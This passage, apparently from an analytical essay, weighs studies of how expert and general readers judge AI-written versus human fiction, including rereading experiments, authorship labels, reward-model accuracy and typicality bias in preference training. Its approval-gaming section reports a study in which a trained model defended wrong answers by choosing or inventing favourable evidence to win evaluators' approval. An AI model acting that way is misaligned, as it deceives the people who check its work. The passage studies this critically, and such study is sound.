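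The 28 experts had also written the 150 human excerpts, following the same instructions as the models. None judged their own work, but when they preferred a human excerpt, they were choosing the work of someone with similar training who had approached the task much as they might have. Having done the task themselves probably made them better judges of it, but it may also have made unfamiliar solutions look like mistakes.

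Loyalty to their peers cannot explain all the experts' choices, because they leaned towards the AI excerpts once the models had been fine-tuned. A taste for one approved style doesn't explain them well either. One expert praised the human passage about Kant for its restraint when it was paired with the prompted AI version. In a second pair, the same passage appeared with a fine-tuned version full of jokes and internet slang, and an expert called the human passage "very distant and expository". All three experts who judged the second pair chose the AI text, although one described it as heavily stylised. If their courses had simply taught them to cut ornament, they should have chosen the plainer passage both times. Chakrabarty and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their results, so it may be clearer than most.

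Some of the experts' language seems to come from creative-writing courses. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl, whose book *The Program Era* describes how these courses shaped American fiction after the Second World War. The courses' slogan was "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s, and "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. One expert who compared two imitations of Junot Díaz rejected the AI version because it tells where the original shows. Experts who favoured the fine-tuned text about Kant praised its narrative voice. McGurl thinks such principles reflect changing beliefs about identity, labour and class as well as about writing. If he is right, a panel trained in 1955 might have given voice much less weight and so produced a different answer key.

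As with Bourdieu's account of class, a lesson's origin doesn't show that the lesson is false. "Show, don't tell" may have lasted because readers enjoy working things out. But if the judges all learned the same rule, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement among people who reached it independently. The best test would be to give the same excerpts to experts with other kinds of training. If crime editors and self-taught novelists also rejected the prompted excerpts, schooling would be a poor explanation for the MFA writers' verdicts.

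### Trained readers who were less united

*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026), a study from Japan, offers a partial comparison. The researchers recruited people who had studied Japanese literature or creative writing or who worked as writers or editors. Fifty-eight of them read the openings of 25 stories by professional and amateur writers and ranked four endings for each: the author's own, one by ChatGPT-4 given only the opening, one by ChatGPT-4 given detailed instructions, and one combining the model's writing with a human author's. The researchers gave 10 points for a first place, 7 for a second, 4 for a third and 1 for a last place, so a type of ending with average popularity would total 137.5 points over the 25 stories.

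| Ending | Average total |
| --- | --- |
| Human and AI together | 145.0 |
| Author's own | 139.6 |
| AI with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| AI with no guidance | 130.7 |

Only the gap between the first and last rows was clearly larger than chance would produce. The trained readers did not reliably prefer the authors' own endings to those ChatGPT-4 wrote with detailed instructions. Results also depended far more on the story than on how the ending was produced, varying about ten times as much within each kind of ending as between kinds.

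People disagreed most about the authors' own endings, which received both the highest and the lowest totals. The collaborative endings had the narrowest spread. Asano and Bastos conclude that AI mainly reduces variation in how people rate a text and does little to raise the average rating. In two group discussions with seven participants, people described the collaborative endings as polished and safe but lacking in originality. An answer key that relies on agreement among judges may therefore favor writing that merely offends nobody. Dropping every pair with a split verdict might also remove the most ambitious work.

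The Japanese results show that a literary background does not by itself make readers unanimously reject AI prose. They do not show that the American experts' verdicts were parochial, because the language, task and model were all different, and the AI had a human opening to build on. The Japanese group was also less specialised, since only 62% reported writing fiction or having a qualification in the field. One of the researchers had also written some of the stories.

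Literary prizes raise a similar problem, because their judges are experts by most definitions. In the dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize winner, the jury praised the story's precision, while a blogger called its metaphors nonsensical. An answer key based on the jury's verdict would mark the blogger wrong. A key based on MFA-trained readers might well mark the jury wrong, because the experts in the excerpt study often objected to overwrought images. Comparing the two sides' credentials would not settle which is right about a metaphor.

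### Writers who learned that they had preferred AI text

A few weeks after the blind comparisons, Tuhin Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 experts for about an hour each. They now learned that an AI had written excerpts they had preferred. Chakrabarty and Dhillon sort their reactions into five kinds: questioning their criteria for good writing, contrasting how people and models write, looking for a technical explanation, feeling shock, and reconsidering what they had believed AI could not do. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing, and some came to doubt their expertise.

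Identifying who wrote a passage is a different skill from judging its quality, and the experts had been asked only to judge quality. A writer who picked the livelier of two passages and gave sound reasons has no cause to withdraw them on learning that a model wrote it, because the sentences haven't changed. The discovery gives her reason to doubt her judgment only if she had assumed that good prose must come from a person, or had relied on signs of human authorship when judging quality. Many understandably felt shaken anyway, since they had just learned that they preferred a machine's work to their colleagues' work.

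The change in criteria is more serious for anyone who wants an answer key. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that the writers moved towards defining the purpose of writing by its process and intention instead of its aesthetic quality. The surprise may have helped them reach a considered view, since a person can reasonably value a story partly because someone meant it. They may also have been protecting human writing after it lost a comparison on the old criteria. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, partly because the interviewer had also run the study and the writers may have felt obliged to explain themselves to him. It would help to know whether the same writers would choose differently if they judged the excerpts blind again.

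If process and intention are part of literary quality, blind verdicts are an incomplete answer key because they leave both out. This applies equally to the experts' rejection of prompted text and their preference for fine-tuned text. A critic may give up blind verdicts and argue that AI prose is worse because nobody meant it, but general readers who didn't know where an excerpt came from could hardly be at fault for overlooking that. If the critic keeps blind verdicts as the key, the fine-tuned models' excerpts that the experts preferred have to count as the better writing.

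## Whether readers would revise their own verdicts

If expert verdicts are a doubtful standard for judging a reader's choice, her own later judgment might be a better one. Suppose a general reader picks the AI passage, rereads both passages a week later and decides that she chose badly. A critic can then call her first choice a mistake without appealing to anyone else's taste. The critic is comparing that choice with her considered verdict, the judgment she would reach by her own standards after understanding the text and having time to reread it.

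The three positions lead to different expectations about this test. If the readers were misled, as a follower of Hume would say, they should tire of the AI prose. If tastes only differ, most readers should stand by their choices. On the third view, readers will change their minds where they had believed something false about the page, perhaps after misreading it, and seldom otherwise.

### Taste, noise and correctable error

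Suppose 100 general readers compare two stories and 60 choose the AI one. A researcher later gives the same people more time and a chance to reread, then asks them again. The table shows three results she might get.

| Pattern | AI both times | AI, then human | Human, then AI | Human both times | Total for AI, second time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taste | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Noise | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 60 |
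| Correctable error | 30 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 35 |

In the first row, people have settled preferences that differ. In the second, nobody has a settled preference, and each person has a 60% chance of choosing the AI story each time they are asked. Nearly half switch when asked again, but equal numbers switch each way, so the total choosing the AI story stays the same. In the third row, most of those who switch move in the same direction once conditions improve.

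The first round of voting is identical in all three cases, and two readers picked at random would disagree 48% of the time. Low agreement between readers therefore can't distinguish taste from noise, and telling them apart requires asking the same person twice. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, whose kappa was close to zero, may have had firm and varied tastes or may have been close to guessing.

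The researcher also needs to count switches in both directions. If she went back only to the 60 people who had chosen the AI story, 24 of them (40%) would now prefer the human one in the noise case. This would look like a large correction, although nobody had learned anything.

Even a shift in one direction is not always a correction. A reader may change her verdict because a confident critic intimidated her or because a fourth compulsory reading bored her. Her later verdict has more authority than her earlier one only if she made it in conditions she herself would call better.

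### What happens when people reread

*Literary processing and interpretation* (Dixon, Bortolussi and colleagues, 1993) tested whether literary writing gains more than other writing from a second reading. The participants were 45 psychology students at the University of Alberta who had taken at most one university literature course. About half read "Emma Zunz", a Jorge Luis Borges story about a woman who avenges her father. The others read "Death Was Her Dowry", a murder story from a true-detective magazine. On seven-point scales, the students said whether the story was good literature, whether they had enjoyed it and whether they would recommend it. They then reread it and answered the same questions.

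The magazine story's three average scores added up to 12.3 after the first reading, compared with 10.9 for Borges's story. After the second reading, Borges's story led by 13.4 to 12.9, having gained 2.54 points while the magazine story gained 0.61. The difference between these gains was 1.94, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 3.56, so it was probably not due to chance.

This result supports the view that untrained readers undervalue good prose at first, but less strongly than it appears to. Each student read only one of the stories, so nobody switched preference from one to the other. Borges's final lead was only half a point, and the magazine story still scored slightly higher on enjoyment alone. Readers also didn't tire of the magazine story, though Hume's theory suggests they should have.

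In a second experiment, Dixon and colleagues tried to find out what the students had come to appreciate. The narrator of "Emma Zunz" often admits to being unsure what happened. The researchers removed words such as "perhaps" from 17 passages, about 5% of the text, and gave the altered story to similar students. Among those who read for pleasure more than three hours a week, the gain from rereading was 2.78 points smaller than for the original. The change made no clear difference among those who read less. The more frequent readers seem to have responded to a subtle feature of the narration, although few of them had read much serious literature.

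However, the altered story finished with almost the same total as the original, 13.3 against 13.4. Its gain was smaller mainly because it started higher, at 12.0. The uncertain narrator may have made the original harder to like at first but no better liked in the end. The groups were small, so this could be chance, but it suggests that students liked the story more the second time because they could follow it better.

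In *Understanding and Appreciating Literary Texts Through Rereading*, Kuijpers and Hakemulder (2018) investigated this possibility in three experiments, using the same Borges story in Dutch, the opening of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, and an Ambrose Bierce story about a hanging. In each experiment, some people read the original twice, and others read a version with literary devices removed twice. For Rushdie and Bierce, the researchers replaced metaphors, repetition and unusual phrasing with plain language.

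| Readers | Text | Change in appreciation, original | Change in appreciation, altered version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97 language and literature students | Borges, reread at once | +0.19 | +0.41 |
| Same group of students | Borges, reread after a week | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| 51 book-club members | Rushdie | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| 49 friends and relatives of students | Bierce | +0.06 | −0.08 |

Only the book-club members clearly liked their text more the second time, and their liking rose by exactly the same amount for the plain version and the original. In all three experiments, people who felt they understood a text better also tended to like it more. Kuijpers and Hakemulder conclude that rereading raises appreciation mainly through this sense of understanding, whether or not the text is literary. But the book-club members' sense of understanding rose by 0.78 for Rushdie's original and only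 0.27 for the plain version, so it can't fully explain their equal gains in liking. The researchers measured perceived understanding, which may differ from actual understanding.

These later experiments are a better guide than Dixon and colleagues' first one, because they compare versions of the same text instead of two unrelated stories. They give little reason to think that rereading alone would turn general readers against smooth prose. Readers who did not follow a difficult human-written passage the first time might still think better of it after a second reading.

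A week is also a short time. Van Peer and Chesnokova argue in *Reading and Rereading* (2018) that over the long term people value literary texts more for their form and structure than for their content. If they are right, the most important revisions may happen after most experiments have ended.

### Repeated exposure to good and bad paintings

Psychologists have studied repetition more thoroughly with pictures. In the mere exposure effect, having encountered something before is enough to make people like it more. James Cutting (2003) tested this with Impressionist paintings. According to (Roughly) Daily, he showed them to undergraduates for two seconds at a time over a lecture course. He showed lesser-known works four times as often as famous ones, and his students then preferred the lesser-known works more often than did a group who had not seen them. Cutting concluded that familiarity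 does much to explain which paintings become canonical.

If he is right, a reader who came to prefer the experts' favourite after seeing it several times might only have become used to it, whatever its quality.

The philosopher Aaron Meskin and three colleagues doubted that familiarity was enough, because all the paintings Cutting used were good. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes their own experiment, which compared landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais with pictures by Thomas Kinkade, an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Over 100 students took part, according to the University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*. An experimental group saw some of the pictures once and others four or five times during their classes. Both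 this group and a control group then rated all the pictures.

Exposure made people like Kinkade's paintings less, but not Millais's. The press release quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked the Millais paintings more, but Meskin and colleagues claim in their article only that liking for them did not fall. They suggest a rough test of bad art, which is whether people like it less the more they see it.

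This is Hume's prediction, and the Kinkade result is the best evidence for it here. But the pictures came from only two painters, whose work differs in many ways besides quality. People might tire of bright colours or glowing windows in a good painting too. When choosing pictures for a follow-up, the researchers considered Armen Eloyan, whose paintings critics had described as deliberately bad, but dropped him because after a while they started to like his work. If researchers remove a painter from the "bad" group because they like his work more with exposure, they can't then use that group to show that people like bad art less with exposure. This circularity doesn't affect the original experiment, because Kinkade had his reputation beforehand.

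Not much of this transfers directly to prose. A student can take in a painting in two seconds without trying, whereas reading a story takes effort, and a second reading may change what she thinks happened in it. Better understanding may therefore offset any loss of liking through repetition. The finding that repetition can lower liking as well as raise it also applies to prose, so a researcher can't assume that familiarity will always favour whatever people see most. The number of repetitions may matter too. A song can improve over the first few hearings and become tiresome by the twentieth, and a study with only one rereading of a story would miss any similar decline.

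Few people read the same AI story five times, but many now meet the same habits of phrasing in hundreds of different texts. A simile that pleased a reader in the first AI story might irritate her in the thirtieth. An experiment to test this would vary how many AI stories people read before judging a new one. A comparison group would read the same number of human stories, to separate weariness with AI writing from weariness with fiction in general.

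Sales figures provide only indirect evidence of whether readers would revise their verdicts. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions research by Tuhin Chakrabarty on more than 14,000 self-published titles, in which books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. This doesn't show that readers grew tired of the prose, because people buy most books before reading them, and someone who generates a book quickly may also spend less on its cover and advertising.

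### Complete stories instead of excerpts

Another way to improve the conditions is to give people a whole story, because some faults, such as an ending that doesn't follow from the beginning, can't appear in a 450-word excerpt. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) compared three stories from established literary journals with three similar ones they produced with ChatGPT. Participants each read one story, which took about five minutes, and rated the AI stories as higher in quality and more absorbing.

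The shortness of excerpts therefore doesn't fully explain why general readers like AI prose. Not every comparison has the same result, though. Appel, Malecki and colleagues gave 380 people a story by either ChatGPT or a student. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but felt less drawn into the world of the AI stories, which the researchers attribute to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. The difference between the two studies' results is hard to interpret because one compared ChatGPT with published authors and the other with students. ChatGPT did better against the published authors, perhaps only because their stories were harder to read.

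A story that takes five minutes to read is still short, and both experiments used models that are now well out of date. Longer stories might expose more faults in AI writing, or more of the difficulty that puts general readers off literary fiction.

### What happens when readers learn who wrote a text

People can also learn something about a text without rereading it. In their first experiment, Sears and Weisberg told half the participants that a human had written the story they read and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. People rated a story higher when they thought a human had written it. The Indian Express quotes the researchers as writing that "people actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse."

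In two further experiments, participants read a human story and an AI story and guessed which was which. The Indian Express reports that 39.4% guessed correctly in the first of these and 52% in the second, months later, with 2,587 participants across all three experiments. The 39.4% figure is well below the 50% expected by chance, which means many people mistook the AI story for the human one. Those who relied on the language or on their own enjoyment tended to guess wrong. People who called themselves knowledgeable about AI did better, but those who said the same about fiction did not.

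Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, examined the effect of labels more closely. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, including a sonnet, a dream and Cockney. The researchers took 30 of these in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people to choose, in each of five pairs, the version that better matched the named style.

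| What readers saw | Share choosing the AI version |
| --- | --- |
| No information about authorship | 55.3% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% |
| Labels the wrong way round | 61.5% |

The gap between correct and reversed labels was 13.7 points for the human readers and 34.3 points for thirteen language models judging the same pairs. Replacing the readers with models would therefore have made the problem worse.

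Other experiments have found the same penalty. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes a series in which participants gave both poems and stories by ChatGPT lower ratings when told that a machine was the author. This happened whether the characters were people, animals or robots.

This evidence suggests that a reader who liked a story would lower her opinion of it after learning that an AI wrote it. It doesn't directly show readers revising their verdicts, because Sears and Weisberg, like Haverals and Martin, gave different labels to different people. People disagree about whether a reader who revised her verdict this way would be correcting an error.

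A reader who revises her verdict after learning that an AI wrote a passage is arguably introducing a bias, because the words have not changed. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, correct labels moved choices 7.5 points away from the AI version, and reversed labels moved them 6.2 points away from Queneau's, so the AI label counted about equally against whichever text carried it. If the label worked by making people read more carefully and notice real faults in the AI text, it should have hurt Queneau's less. Who wrote a passage is also irrelevant to whether it sounds like Cockney, so the charge of bias is convincing in this experiment.

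A reader who thinks less of a story after learning that a language model wrote it is arguably correcting an error, because she valued the story partly for its origin. Suppose a story about a dying parent moved her partly because she assumed that the writer was drawing on experience. If a language model wrote it, her assumption was false, and she has good reason to withdraw her admiration for the writer's honesty. Gautam Mehra, the founder of an AI research firm, told The Indian Express that "the history and authorship of a passage are part of its value". Many people feel this way about a letter of condolence, which would mean less to them if they learned that the sender had copied it.

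Both arguments can be right, because they concern different judgments. Learning who wrote a text can correct a reader's belief about its sincerity or the effort behind it, but not tell her whether a metaphor makes sense. A rating of "quality" might include either kind of judgment. A researcher could find out which by showing a reader that she gave the same text a high mark under one label and a low mark under another, then asking whether she wanted to keep the difference. If she kept it because she cared who had written the text, the lower mark would be part of her considered verdict. If she was embarrassed and raised the lower mark, she would have identified the bias herself.

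### An experiment that would decide the matter

A better experiment would follow the same readers over several months while keeping authorship hidden. The stories would be complete, several thousand words long and unpublished, so readers couldn't look them up. They would come in pairs, one by a human and one by a current model, written to the same brief. Some models would be prompted and others fine-tuned, because expert readers reacted so differently to the two.

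Suppose 800 general readers take part. After reading each pair, they say which story they prefer and, separately, which is better written. They explain why and answer a few questions about what happened in the stories. The researchers then divide them into four groups of 200:

- The first group judges the pairs again after a week without rereading. This gives an estimate of noise, although people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.
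- The second group rereads both stories after a week and judges again.
- The third group does the same but also sees the reasons that expert readers gave for their verdicts.
- The fourth group rereads the stories with reasons from general readers who disagreed with the experts.

Everyone would judge the pairs again after three months. The researchers would have to remove any remark that reveals the author, such as "this sounds like a chatbot", from the reasons they show readers. Expert readers should go through the same procedure and see the general readers' reasons, since they may have missed something too.

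For a given pair, suppose 120 people in each group first choose the AI story. In the first group, 30 people switch away from it and 30 switch to it, so the total stays at 120. In the second, 50 switch away and 20 switch to it, so the total falls to 90, or from 60% to 45%. The first group's result makes it unlikely that noise explains the fall. The three positions predict different results:

| Position | After rereading alone | After seeing the experts' reasons | Three months later |
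| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The readers were misled | Choices move towards the stories experts prefer | They move further | The change lasts |
| Tastes only differ | Few people switch, and about equally in each direction | Few people switch, or the opposing reasons move just as many | Those who switched tend to go back |
| Parts of a verdict can be wrong | Mostly people who had misunderstood a story switch | Reasons about what the words do have more effect than reasons about taste | The change lasts where it corrected a false belief |

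If the first group constantly switched back and forth, none of the three positions would describe the readers well, because most of them would not have had a preference firm enough to call a taste or a mistake. The group as a whole could still favor AI prose slightly, across many uncertain choices.

The hardest result to interpret would be a large, lasting shift in the third group only. The experts' reasons might have shown people faults they already cared about but had missed, or taught them to care about something new. For example, an expert might point out that a story's last paragraph repeats what the reader already knows. One participant has always disliked repetition and realizes she overlooked it here. Another never minded repetition, but after several such comments she begins to find it clumsy. Both now say their first choice was wrong, but only the first participant had made a mistake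 by the standard she held at the time.

The researchers could reduce this problem by asking participants at the start and end how much they value qualities such as clarity, surprise and strong feeling. A participant who changed her verdict but not her priorities was probably correcting an error, but if her priorities changed too, the experiment may have shaped her taste. The fourth group provides another check. If general readers' reasons moved participants towards the AI stories as easily as experts' reasons moved them away, the participants were probably responding to persuasion.

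These precautions would not remove the difficulty entirely, because people don't always know what they value until they see an example. A reader might give originality a low rating on the first questionnaire. When the experts point out that an image is stock, she might then realise that she had admired the story for seeming original. Their comment would have revealed a standard she already held, but on the second questionnaire it would look like a new one.

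## How far the comparison with approval-gaming holds

People who suspect that AI prose wins over general readers with tricks are treating literature as a case of approval-gaming, where a model wins more approval without doing any better. Wen and colleagues could look for approval-gaming because their experiment had a goal, human verdicts on whether a model had reached it, a training reward that imitated those verdicts, optimization for that reward, and a check that did not depend on the verdicts. Literature has a counterpart to each of these, but some are poor, and the counterpart to the check is an answer key for literary quality, which is what people disagree about.

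### The goal and the human verdict

In the programming task, the developer wanted programs that worked, and evaluators' approval mattered only as evidence that they did. With fiction, approval can be the goal itself. A company that sells bedtime stories may only want its customers to enjoy them, in which case their enjoyment can't be a false sign of success. But a story can win ordinary approval and still fall short if the developer wants prose fit for a literary magazine, or wants readers to be glad a month later that they spent an evening on it. A critic who alleges approval-gaming therefore has to say which goal the developer had, or should have had.

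The human verdicts are more alike, since both come from people with little time. The cases differ in what happens when someone notices how the text works. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model in the reading task defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing favourable evidence. An evaluator who spotted invented evidence would presumably have rejected the answer, so such answers won approval only when evaluators missed the invention.

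Readers of fiction can notice what critics object to and like it anyway. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers compared human and AI stories, said which they enjoyed more and which was kitschier, and explained what they meant by kitsch. Readers favored the AI story in 67% of the enjoyment ratings. Those who associated kitsch with fluency enjoyed the AI story more 80% of the time when they judged it kitschier, but only 52% of the time when they judged the human story kitschier. These readers were not deceived about the fluency. Those who defined kitsch as bad art showed the opposite pattern (29% and 91%), which is unsurprising because their definition already includes a negative judgment.

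### Whether reward models share anyone's taste

A model can game people's approval only if its training reward resembles their approval. In the programming task, the reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other, so raising the reward also raised approval.

This link is much weaker in creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the revised version of a 2025 paper, describes WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 English, 600 Chinese) that tests whether a model can recognise good writing when neither text has obvious faults. Twenty language models answered requests for 51 kinds of writing, from poems to marketing emails. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the answers because they contained factual mistakes or serious grammatical errors, or did not follow the request. Eleven trained annotators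 scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators ranked the texts the same way, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts did not differ too much in length.

Four standard reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with the annotators on an average of 52.7% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Three reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding did better, scoring 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8% on the English pairs.

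The 52.7% average is less reliable than it looks. Two of the four standard models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying mistake. Without those results, the average is about 55%. One of the two is a reward model for mathematics, and there is little reason to expect it to judge poems well. Another of the four scored 62.6% in English, well above chance. The average is still low enough to suggest that reward models which recognise factual errors may judge prose poorly.

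The benchmark also removes much of the disagreement at issue. Before starting, the annotators practised on 50 examples with agreed scores and discussed their differences, and the benchmark excludes pairs without a majority. Their scoring guide gave 3 to creative writing and 2 to competent but predictable writing, so they had to treat predictability as a fault, one of the points on which expert and general readers seem to differ. A reward model that does badly on this benchmark fails to predict the consensus of trained annotators, but it might predict general readers' choices better.

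Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, provide some evidence that it would. They collected 10,794 choices by users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Seven reward models predicted users' choices in two test sets with average accuracies between 60.0% and 68.7%. The models and texts differ too much from those in *Beyond Correctness* for a direct comparison, but current reward models may be somewhat closer to ordinary users' taste than to trained annotators'.

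Jia and colleagues also asked two annotators to look again at 50 of the pairs, and in over 92% of them both answers were acceptable. Users comparing those pairs would have chosen an acceptable answer either way, unlike evaluators in the reading task who approved the model's wrong answer.

For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when people disagreed about an answer or when answers were of similar quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two stories that people like equally, training will favour one of them even though the raters did not. Some of what experts dislike in AI prose may therefore come from quirks of the reward model rather than from mistakes by the raters or the experts.

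### Where the optimization is missing

Approval becomes a less accurate measure once a developer optimises for it, because training reinforces whatever wins approval most easily. This problem does not apply to the result that most favours AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned their models to imitate authors' books, not to please the people who later judged the excerpts. Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the judges' choices on writing quality for 24 of 30 authors.

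The prompted models are more likely cases of approval-gaming, since their developers had presumably given them preference training on all kinds of requests. But Chakrabarty and colleagues compared these models with human writers, not with earlier versions of the models. Wen and colleagues could attribute the change in approval to training because they had outputs from before and after it. A literary version of their experiment would give the same story requests to a model before and after preference training, and ask general readers and experts to compare the stories. If general readers preferred the later stories and experts the earlier ones, preference training would have made the two groups' verdicts diverge. Someone would still have to argue that the experts' verdict was the one that mattered.

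### What the numbers say under different answer keys

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of writing quality, general readers chose the AI excerpt in about 57% of prompted pairs and 70% of fine-tuned pairs. Experts chose it in about 27% and 58%. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a general reader's choice on a pair is independent of an expert's choice on the same pair. If the expert's choice is the answer key, a reader is wrong when she picks the AI excerpt and the expert picks the human one, or the reverse:

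Prompted: 0.57 × 0.73 + 0.43 × 0.27 ≈ 53%

Fine-tuned: 0.70 × 0.42 + 0.30 × 0.58 ≈ 47%

The false positive rate is how often the reader picks the AI excerpt when the key favours the human one. Because her choices are independent of the key, this equals how often she picks the AI excerpt overall, which is 57% and then 70%. The same calculation works for other keys.

| Answer key | Whose choices are marked | Error rate, prompted → fine-tuned | False positive rate, prompted → fine-tuned |
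| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert's choice | General reader's | 53% → 47% | 57% → 70% |
| A general reader's choice | Expert's | 53% → 47% | 27% → 58% |
| The reader's own choice | General reader's | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The reader's considered verdict | General reader's | Unknown | Unknown |

Scored against the expert key, general readers make fewer errors on the fine-tuned text but accept more "wrong" outputs, whereas in Wen and colleagues' experiment the error rate and the false positive rate rose together. Here the error rate falls because the experts' preferences moved towards AI, not because the readers became more careful. Anyone who reported only the false positive rate would conclude that fine-tuned text had made readers easier to fool.

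Even if the experts' judgment is the standard, fine-tuning does not look like approval-gaming. General readers' approval, which was supposed to track the experts', rose by 13 points, while the experts' approval rose by 31. Approval-gaming would produce the opposite pattern, with general readers' approval rising more than the experts'.

Treating general readers' judgments as correct and scoring the experts against them gives the same error rates, and the experts' false positive rate rises more than the readers' does. If a rising false positive rate proved that people were being misled, it would prove that the experts were being misled too.

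A reader's choice could usefully be checked against her considered verdict, but not against itself, since that could never show a mistake. Nobody has gone back to these readers for their considered verdicts, so their error rate by that standard is unknown. It would be zero if they all stood by their choices, and 35% in the invented group of 100 readers with correctable errors, where 35 changed their minds.

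The assumption of independence also matters, because both groups probably agree about some pairs, such as those with one plainly botched excerpt. Based on the four percentages alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 30% to 84% for prompted text and from 12% to 72% for fine-tuned text. Finding the actual rates would require the verdicts on each pair, and those rates could even move in the other direction.

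### A liking for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) identify a typicality bias in raters, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They attribute it to psychological effects such as mere exposure and a tendency to think better of what is easy to read. This bias could matter for literature even if no rater has approved a false statement.

To measure how typical a text is, they use a base model, a language model that has learned to predict ordinary writing but has not yet had further training. The more probable the base model finds a text, the more typical the text is. Leaving out random noise, they suppose that the reward from human ratings has two parts:

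r = q + α log p.

Here q is how well the answer really does its job, p is the probability the base model gives it, and α is how strongly raters favour typical text. The test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score, the more typical answer tended to get a higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

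Preference training amplifies this liking. Putting Zhang and colleagues' reward into the idealised formula for preference training, with β again the strength of optimization, gives

new probability ∝ p^(1 + αβ) × e^(βq).

If several stories are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so they differ only in typicality. Suppose α is 0.5 and a base model writes three equally good openings for a story with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

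| Opening | Before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 58% | 78% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 17% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 15% | 5% | under 1% |

With these numbers, the Bradley–Terry model implies that raters choose A over B 56% of the time and A over C 61% of the time. These preferences are about as slight as general readers' 57% preference for prompted AI text. A model strongly optimized for the raters' preferences almost always writes A.

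The measurement shows that raters favour typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference is a bias. Zhang and colleagues treat correctness as the measure of an answer's real usefulness, so anything else that typical text offers, including clarity, counts towards α. That may be a tolerable simplification for many factual answers. Fiction has no correctness score to hold constant, and some readers want a familiar kind of story. If familiarity is part of what they value, it belongs in q.

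Typicality bias also only partly explains why models repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter open model at successive stages of training, on a scale with a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but the larger drop in points came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference data was used.

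Imitation does not necessarily reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it can make a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. But example texts can introduce particular habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. The people who chose those stories may therefore be responsible for these habits.

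### Liking each story and disliking the collection

Zhang and colleagues asked a model several times for a short story that starts with the words "Without a goodbye". In three of the openings, Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. In two of those three, a man called Liam stares at something. Each opening is competent, and a rater who saw only one would have no reason to mark it down for resembling the other two.

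A reader can therefore like every story in a collection and still be unhappy with the whole. Suppose she rates a familiar kind of story 7 and a stranger kind 6.5, and each further story of the same kind is worth half a point less to her than the one before. Offered one of each, she picks the familiar story. But ten familiar stories are worth 47.5 points in total (7 + 6.5 + 6, down to 2.5), while five of each kind are worth 57.5 (30 + 27.5). If the developer trains a model on her choices between single stories, it will give her ten familiar ones, although she would prefer the mix.

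Each of her choices correctly answered a question about one story, but the developer used her answers to decide what thousands of stories would be like. In the reading task, by contrast, each wrong verdict was a mistake in itself. Replacing general readers with experts would not solve the problem, because experts would also see only two texts at a time.

People notice the sameness when they see outputs side by side. For each kind of text, thirty annotators rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Pairs that a model produced from the same ordinary request averaged 1.83 for jokes, 1.90 for poems and 2.74 for stories. Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether the similarity bothered anyone.

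Researchers still disagree about how similar models' answers are. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

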